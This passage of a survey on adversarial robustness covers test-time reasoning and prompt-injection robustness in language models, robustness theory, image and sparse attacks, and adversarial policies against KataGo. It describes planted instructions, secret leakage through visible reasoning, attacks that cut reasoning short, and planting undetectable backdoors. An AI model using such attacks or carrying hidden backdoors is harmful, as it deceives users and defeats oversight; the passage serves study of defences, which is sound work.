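Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they scored only the final answers, their results agreed with OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It kept a secret contained in its instructions about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with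 the longest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that attackers see only the answer, but many open models also show their reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reasoning contained the secret or other material the attacker wanted. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

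Small risks add up over a long text, as they do over many attacks. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is lost as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can read. An attacker who plants instructions usually wants the model to do something, and the model may still give a safe answer even if its reasoning contains the wrong material. Wu and colleagues caution that a lower score on this measure does not always mean a practical risk. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, since longer reasoning can improve the answer while leaking more in the reasoning itself.

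Hiding the reasoning helps but may not be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that some models use outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction could cause harm before the model answers. Attackers may also find ways to make a model repeat its hidden reasoning.

### Whether the weakness goes away or costs more to exploit

OpenAI's tests with human attackers most directly measure how much harder a model is to attack when it reasons for longer. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced.

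| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts against the longest reasoning as against the shortest. Their average of 22.6 attempts at the longest setting corresponds to a success rate of about 4.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would still have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Prompts that had worked at other reasoning levels became less effective up to level 3, after which their effectiveness hardly changed.

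Attackers can also target the extra computation itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make models reason less, which made o1-mini in particular easier to fool, though a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning. An attacker with white-box access who could feed unrestricted numerical inputs directly into the model quickly approached a 100% success rate. Ordinary users don't have such access, but the result shows that inputs that defeat the model still exist.

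The arithmetic and web-page tasks are the best evidence that test-time computation might do more than increase the computation an attack needs, because attack success rates on them reached zero. But that result covers only the attacks that Zaremba and colleagues tried, and they say better ones may exist. A better attack on DiffPure removed more than 20 points of its apparent robustness within a year. For now, test-time computation mostly makes attacks need more computation, and in image classifiers it also made the defence take more computation to evaluate.

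Extra computation at test time may still be useful when combined with training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already robust, for instance from adversarial training, and when attacked inputs resemble the training data. This also held for white-box attacks on images, and less robust models began to benefit when the attacker's budget was smaller. If that pattern is general, test-time computation will help least in the models that most need protection.

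## Whether vulnerability can be removed in principle

Defences may have fallen short because nobody has found the right method, or because no method can work. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers have not found the right algorithm yet. A fifth possibility is that a robust classifier exists but is too complicated for a network of practical size. There are theorems about all of these except the missing algorithm, which remains as the explanation if the others fail. Each theorem makes assumptions about the data that real photographs may not satisfy.

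### Whether a robust and accurate function exists

One argument that vulnerability cannot be removed comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) illustrates it with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, where a point's class depends on whether its first coordinate is positive or negative. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the first coordinate averages 1/n. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, the first coordinate is typically about 0.018 from zero, and at least 98% of points have one within 0.134 of zero. Nearly every point is therefore close to the boundary between the classes, so a small change can move it across even if the classifier is perfect.

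But a point that crosses this boundary has changed class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two definitions of robustness that give different results here. The first requires the classifier to keep giving the answer that was right for the original input, while the second requires the right answer for the altered input. A perfect classifier on the sphere is robust only under the second definition. A network that labels a slightly altered image of a pig an airliner fails under both, and the sphere example does not explain that failure.

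*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d other features is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted slightly toward the label, by η.

With 10,000 faint features and η = 0.03, the average of the features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so the same attacker can't reverse it.

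This applies to any classifier, and the proof is short. Let u be the probability that a classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree, and v the probability that it follows the first feature when they disagree. Without an attack, the faint features point to the true label, so the classifier makes an error if it contradicts both kinds or wrongly follows the first. The attack reverses the faint features. The classifier is then right if it follows a correct first feature, or if it contradicts both kinds when both are wrong. Therefore

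clean error = pu + (1 − p)v

robust accuracy = pv + (1 − p)u

Because p is at least one half, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. When p is 95%, that multiple is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

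The most accurate classifier is not always robust, even with unlimited data. In the task Tsipras and colleagues studied, a fairly good robust classifier still exists. They proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds it, while ordinary training finds one with under 1% robust accuracy.

The task may also be unfair. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. Suppose the true label is +1 but the first feature is −1. If the attacker also reverses the faint features, the input looks exactly like a member of class −1, and no classifier could be expected to label it +1.

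Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real image collections are as close together as such arguments require. For every training image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. Two images of different classes must be more than twice as far apart as the largest change an attacker is allowed to make, or the attacker could turn both into the same image.

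| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

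If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that has perfect accuracy against any attack with a budget below r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker with a budget below r can only move the image by less than r, so it stays closer to its own class than to any other and the classifier's answer does not change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual budget.

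Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. Their measurements show that the task of Tsipras and colleagues is a poor model of these image collections, because the classes in that task overlap. The measurements don't quite prove that a perfect classifier exists, because the theorem needs distances to every possible image of a class and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they could measure only the images in the collections.

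Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks within the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 turned the image into a fairly clear picture of something else, even though photographs of different classes are at least 0.2 apart. The classes must therefore come much closer together than the photographs in them do. This probably rules out 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy could still rise well above the present record, because people recognise most of the attacked images that the best network gets wrong.

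### Whether the available data are enough

A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to identify from the available examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task where this happens. The task has two classes whose centres are exact opposites, and each example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise.

Suppose each example has 10,000 values. The centre of the "yes" class is 1 or −1 in each position, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use the values of a single "yes" example as the weights of a linear classifier. A new "yes" example will score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. Its score is almost never negative, so one training example is enough for excellent accuracy on clean examples.

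But most of the weights' size comes from the noise in that one example. Their average magnitude is about 4.1, so an attacker who can move each value by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200. That is enough to make about half the answers wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the average magnitude falls to about 1.5. The attacker can then lower a typical score of 10,000 by only about 3,800, so the classifier is robust.

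Schmidt and colleagues proved that, if the noise in this model is scaled so that one example is still enough for accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the number of values in each input. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm can do better. For a fixed ε and ignoring constants, √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image. Enough data for accuracy can therefore be too little for robustness, whatever the algorithm, though robustness is still attainable in this model with more examples.

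The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either 1 or −1, and rounding the input before classifying it undoes any change smaller than 1, so the learner again needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, was much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

Bubeck and colleagues, by contrast, proved that if a robust classifier exists within a known set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a version of Schmidt's task with 2ᵈ possible centres, that number is proportional to d. They took this as evidence that lack of data is not the basic obstacle. But their method compares all the candidates, which could take exponentially long.

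Some of the extra examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part depends on labels. This fits the gains that adversarial training made from automatically labelled images. However, more data can at first widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, as *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for simple models like Schmidt's.

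Changing the training method can also help robustness carry over from training images to new ones. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This raised the robust accuracy of their best TRADES network on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%, but slightly reduced the robust accuracy of the network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

No amount of data is enough to guarantee robustness if the learner must succeed on every possible distribution of inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which inputs are strings of bits and the first two bits are always equal. The right answer is either the first bit or the second, but both rules fit every example, so the learner can't determine which is right. An attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so for at least one of them the learner is wrong at least half the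 time. They extended this argument to every non-trivial set of rules.

They also found that robust learning can fail under the uniform distribution, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if 40 particular bits are all 1. A random string has about a one in a trillion chance of meeting this condition, so the learner sees only "no" examples and cannot find out which bits matter. An attacker who can flip 20 bits can often turn a string into a "yes". However, the task is learnable if the attacker can flip only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

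These results rule out a general-purpose guarantee of robust learning. A developer has to rely either on assumptions about the particular kind of data or on a learner that can obtain labels for inputs it chooses. Such a learner would resolve both examples.

### Whether the computation is feasible

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task that is easy to learn when there is no attacker, and for which a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier. They proved that algorithms that use the data only through averages over many examples, including the gradient-based methods that train neural networks, would need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs to learn a robust classifier for this task.

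Gourdeau and colleagues later gave a simpler construction.

1. Start with any problem that is computationally hard to learn.
2. Write each bit of the input three times, so that a majority vote recovers it even if an attacker flips one copy.
3. Add the correct answer to the end of the input as one extra bit.

Appending the correct label to each input of a hard learning problem makes the problem easy, because an ordinary learner can read that last bit and always be right. If an attacker can flip the bit, a robust learner has to ignore it and solve the original problem. The same holds for an attacker who can flip k bits if every other bit is written 2k + 1 times. The proof assumes only that some problems are hard to learn.

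Other researchers used cryptography. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a classifier robust to changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but that is infeasible to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) distinguishes this situation from a worse one, in which no robust classifier can even be run efficiently.

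So no efficient method can turn every easy learning problem into an easy robust one, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. This may not apply to photographs, because all these tasks were designed to hide the robust answer, and nothing suggests that the difference between cats and dogs is similarly hidden. Human vision shows that fairly robust recognition can run on feasible hardware. It is weaker evidence that such recognition can be learned, since people inherit much of their visual system.

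### Weaknesses that nobody can detect

Cryptography also limits what an inspector can establish about a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier, so that someone with a secret key can change an input to get a different answer. The method uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. A customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly tell the altered model from an unaltered one.

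For some simpler models, which learn from randomly chosen features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. To plant the backdoor, the developer needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can use the prescribed algorithm and data. This result does not cover deep networks in general.

Failed attacks therefore cannot prove that a model from an untrusted developer is robust, however many experts try. The theorem does not show that honest training produces such weaknesses. It may still be possible to counter a backdoor that cannot be detected. For example, the customer could apply randomized smoothing, whose guarantee against small changes holds even if the base classifier has a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting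 them.

### Whether a network of practical size can be robust

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related robustness to the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise should allow. They proved that its Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, must then be at least of the order of

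√(nd/p)

A model with about n parameters, just enough to fit n examples, has a slope of at least about √d. Keeping the slope near 1 takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of distributions such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. When inputs have this property, a function with a gentle slope takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. The probability that such a function matches the random errors in n labels therefore falls exponentially with nd/L², where L is the slope. More parameters provide more functions to choose from, but the number of substantially different functions grows only exponentially with the number of parameters, p. For one of them to match the errors, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

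ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images of 150,528 values each, so nd is about 190 billion, almost a hundred times the size of the two-billion-parameter certified network of Hu and colleagues. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, nd is only 154 million, and the record network has 366 million parameters but is still not fully robust. A large enough network is necessary under the theorem's assumptions, but the CIFAR-10 network shows that it is not sufficient.

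The figure of 190 billion is only a rough guide. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, which would lower the effective d. The exact theorem also contains small constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with a division by 512. For a two-billion-parameter network on ImageNet, √(nd/p) is about 10, so the guaranteed minimum slope is below 0.02, which excludes almost nothing. How the bound changes with n, d and p is more informative than any particular parameter count.

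Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) presents versions without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers, among other cases, models with several outputs and examples that are not independent. The condition that the model fits noise is harder to remove. If a network's training is stopped early, or uses each of several hundred million generated images only once or twice, the network may never fit the noise, in which case the law does not apply.

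Bastounis and colleagues report that, for any fixed depth and layer widths, every accurate network of that shape is unstable on some well-separated data, while a larger network is both accurate and stable on the same data. In a related construction, two perfectly accurate networks can have almost identical weights even though one is robust and the other fragile. A network can therefore be too small to be both accurate and stable, but a large enough one still needs a training method that finds the right weights.

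### Why ordinary training finds fragile functions

None of these theorems explains why networks trained on photographs are so fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. The faint features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are a simple example.

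To test this, they altered training images so that an ordinary network assigned them to other classes, and then changed the labels to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled ones much better than chance. Because the visible content of the training pictures didn't match their labels, the network must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added.

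This is strong evidence that the fragile patterns aren't just noise or accidents of one network. It also helps explain why attacks transfer, since different networks can learn the same patterns from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues also claimed that networks trained only on robust features become robust. In the annotated reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts their first result but is less convinced that these networks would withstand new attacks.

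Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar effect with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. When they trained it in the ordinary way but only on the pixels that best predicted the label, it was more robust than an adversarially trained classifier. As they let it use more pixels, it became more accurate but less robust. Fragile features can therefore be avoided, at least in simple cases, but a network that avoids them loses information that helps predict the label.

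A 2025 account instead locates the weakness inside the network. Networks seem to represent more features than they have independent directions for, which is called superposition. The features' directions therefore overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of them by only 0.2, the "dog" signal rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a real dog might raise it. Ordinary images cause little of this interference because few features are active at once and their overlaps tend to cancel.

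On this account, removing fragile patterns from the data would not be enough, because an attack could work even if every feature were sensible by itself. A network could become more robust by representing fewer features, which would lower its accuracy, or by having more directions to keep them apart, which would require a larger network. Both effects fit what adversarial training does in practice, but fragile features would also explain them, and both explanations may well be true.

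## Robustness to attacks a model was not trained against

Developers of the networks with the leading benchmark scores knew the test in advance and trained against the norm, and roughly the perturbation size, that it would use. Real attackers can change inputs in other ways, and a network that resists the expected kind of change may have little protection against others.

### Why one budget does not cover another

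Linear classifiers show the problem exactly. Suppose two classifiers for CIFAR-10 images both give a picture a score of 0.7, and both change their answer if the score falls below zero. The first gives each of the 3,072 input values a weight of size 0.01. The second gives weights of size 0.2 to the 60 colour values of 20 pixels and ignores the rest of the picture. The table shows how far an attacker can lower each score.

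| What the attacker may do | Spread-out weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| ℓ∞ change of 16/255 | 1.93 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 change of 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Change any 20 pixels freely | up to 0.60 | up to 12 |

The concentrated classifier withstands the standard attack but not the other three. Adversarial training in ℓ∞ discourages reliance on many weak features, so it favours concentrated classifiers. A pixel attack depends only on the largest weights, which that training may leave in place or even increase.

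Measurements on deep networks show a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with eight kinds of attack. Two were the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The other six were ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, whose details the attacker optimises.

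They tested each attack at six strengths and compared a network's accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training on that attack. A score of 50 means the network reached half that accuracy. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ training, with clean accuracy in per cent.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
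| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

The network trained at 8/255 held up fairly well against ℓ2 attacks and at other ℓ∞ budgets, up to 32/255. Against the six unfamiliar attacks, it did less than half as well as the specialists but three times as well as an undefended network. Training at 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score further but lowered the scores for ℓ2 and the unfamiliar attacks. A developer who looked only at ℓ∞ results would choose the 16/255 network, although the one trained at 4/255 is more accurate on clean images and better protected against all the other attacks.

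Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did better on the six unfamiliar attacks, with an average score of up to 50.7. Kang and colleagues therefore recommended ℓ2 training as the baseline for this kind of test, although most research used ℓ∞.

### Harder tests and worst cases

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title, with 18 new attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their main score is the mean accuracy under eight of the new attacks, at a strength that still left the pictures recognisable to people. A ResNet-50 (a mid-sized network) adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 had 54.5% accuracy on clean images and 38.9% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, but averaged 10.0% under the eight new attacks. It did best against a pattern of wood-grain rings, at 23.9%, and worst against overlaid coloured polygons, at 0.7%. The same network without adversarial training averaged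 1.6%.

Some large modern networks did better without any adversarial training. One version of ConvNeXt V2 had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 19.2% under the new ones. DINOv2, which had also done well in the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, had the highest average, but it was still only 27.7%. General progress in computer vision has therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, though it has done little against small ℓ∞ changes. These networks differ from the ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters.

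An average can also hide a complete failure against one attack, which matters because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) therefore also reported worst cases. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and scored every result as a percentage of what a small network trained on that exact attack achieved. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30.

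No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so a score of 3.30 means that the network was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Scores are measured relative to the specialists' accuracy, so the low scores do not simply reflect attacks that are impossible to resist. However, one very strong setting out of 180 is enough to give a network a low worst-case score.

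Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist. Against elastic warping, no network averaged more than 38.48.

The methods that raised the standard benchmark scores did not fix this. In further experiments by Dai and colleagues, training with a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the models became less robust to elastic warping. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they fitted the training attack too closely.

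### A contest with no list of attacks

Developers can eventually prepare for any fixed list of attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that did not limit attackers to such a list. A model would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have its code and weights and could submit any picture. A single picture would break the defence if several human judges all agreed that it clearly showed one of the two and the model gave the other label.

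The model could decline to answer on any number of the attackers' pictures. To stop it from declining everything, the rules required it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures and to get all of those answers right. This is close to the standard of Christiano, one of the organisers, that a model should behave acceptably on every input.

The contest organisers made the task, telling birds from bicycles, as easy as they could while still requiring machine learning. People do this reliably, and ordinary networks could already do it almost perfectly on unaltered photographs. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half was for attackers. The organisers had not yet decided the total.

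The contest was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. Brown and colleagues warned that a worthless defence could pass it. Their example added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1, which stopped both pixel attacks by masking the information those attacks needed.

According to the contest's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the main phase would start once the warm-up attacks had been "conclusively solved". Those attacks cut an undefended network's accuracy from 98.8% on ordinary pictures to as low as 2.5%. The main phase seems never to have opened, and there is no sign that anyone won the prize. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, an entry in the software directory Good First Issue. The contest's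 apparent end is weak evidence about whether the task is possible, because organisers abandon contests for many reasons. But it left the field without a public test of the standard that best fits real attackers.

### Training against several attacks

The most direct remedy is to train on several attacks together. For each training image, the program runs every attack and trains on the version that gives the highest loss. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks.

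Kang and colleagues gained almost no robustness from the extra computation that joint training requires. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks raised the best average score on the six unfamiliar attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to training on elastic warping gave worse results than training on moderate warping alone.

In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the network with the best average score, 67.76, was trained on a union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. But a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks did nearly as well, scoring 65.44, and had higher clean accuracy (91.8% compared with 88.9%). Both were trained with extra images. Without them, the union method scored 63.54 and its clean accuracy fell to 81.5%, so the extra images may have contributed more than the additional attacks did.

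Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain from the same union method, which raised the score on a CIFAR-10 version of their test from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% figure is doubtful, because elsewhere they report 41.5% and 45.8% for networks trained on a single norm. A network trained only at ℓ∞ 4/255, with 50 million generated images, reached 51.5%, which is as good as the union method.

Another approach is to try to cover every change people would hardly notice. Perceptual adversarial training limits how different an attacked picture can look from the original, estimating the difference by comparing the values the two pictures produce inside an image classifier. On 100 ImageNet classes, its average accuracy under Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best single-norm training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's internal features raised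 this to 29.5%. The same two methods had the two best worst-case scores in *MultiRobustBench*, 3.04 and 3.30, but their clean accuracy was only about 72%.

Kaufmann and colleagues did about as well with less compute by combining ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, which alters the training images without using an attacker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under unfamiliar attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under attack, so it can supplement adversarial training but cannot replace it.

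All these methods choose the training attacks before anyone uses the model. Continual robust training instead updates the model whenever a new attack appears. The main risk is that the model loses its robustness to old attacks as it learns to resist the new one. *Auto-ART* describes a 2025 method that adds a penalty based on the network's output scores to reduce this risk. Its developers tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks. It preserved robustness to earlier attacks better, but it gives no guarantee against types of attack outside its training. An attacker can also keep using a new attack until somebody notices it and retrains the model. *Auto-ART* still ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five open problems in 2026.

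### Twenty free pixels

The clearest current figures come from work on sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests published CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels.

| Network's training | Networks tested | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 5 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
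| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 4 | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| Adversarial, sparse changes | 2 | 34.8% and 58.0% |

The lowest figure, 3.1%, is for a network from Wang and colleagues, who set the ℓ∞ record in 2023. Adversarial training in ℓ∞ still provides some protection, since an attacker must change roughly four times as many pixels to do the same damage as to an ordinary network. An ordinary network had 6.0% accuracy after five pixels were changed and 0.1% after ten.

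On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) reduced the accuracy of four networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks to between 4.0% and 26.4%, and that of an undefended network to 3.3%.

Sparse attacks are difficult to run well because setting a pixel to a completely different colour is a large change, and a gradient describes only the effect of small ones. The new attack therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidate pixels and their new colours. It then runs the network on the changed image and keeps the change only if it brings the network closer to an error. Without this check, accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 images was 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points higher.

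The check matters most for the networks trained against sparse changes. The more robust of the two had 84.0% accuracy under one version of the gradient attack used in its training. A random search reduced this to 61.4%, and the new attack reduced it to 58.0%. The attacker's budget was the same each time, so about 26 points of the apparent robustness applied only to one way of searching for pixels to change. Training against the kind of change the attacker uses is still far better than training against another kind, but the robustness may not carry over even to a better attack of the same kind.

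Robustness carries over to similar attacks, such as ℓ∞ changes of a somewhat different size or moderate ℓ2 changes. Across a varied set of unfamiliar attacks, adversarially trained networks typically reach about 40% to 70% of the accuracy of networks trained specifically against each attack, depending on the test. Against the worst attack in such a set, they keep almost no accuracy. A robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 is therefore good evidence only about attackers who stay near that limit, not about those who can choose a different kind of change.

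## Game-playing systems and language models

The image classifiers in these tests recognise altered pictures less well than people do, so their weakness might only reflect limited ability and might fade as systems improve. Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs play far better than any person and an attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that Go is already a contest against an opponent, so playing well and resisting attack do not have to conflict.

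### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

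Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played many games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights or compute gradients. It steered the game into a position that KataGo misjudged, whereas attacks on image models alter an input slightly.

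The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then repeated the attack against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary also beat the version of KataGo without the rule against early passing.

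| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than 10 points either way. Search clearly helps, but using about 2,400 times more of it lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 points.

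The adversary loses even to amateurs. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 processor, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10%.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. People have since beaten both with the same attack.

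### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. But after about 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

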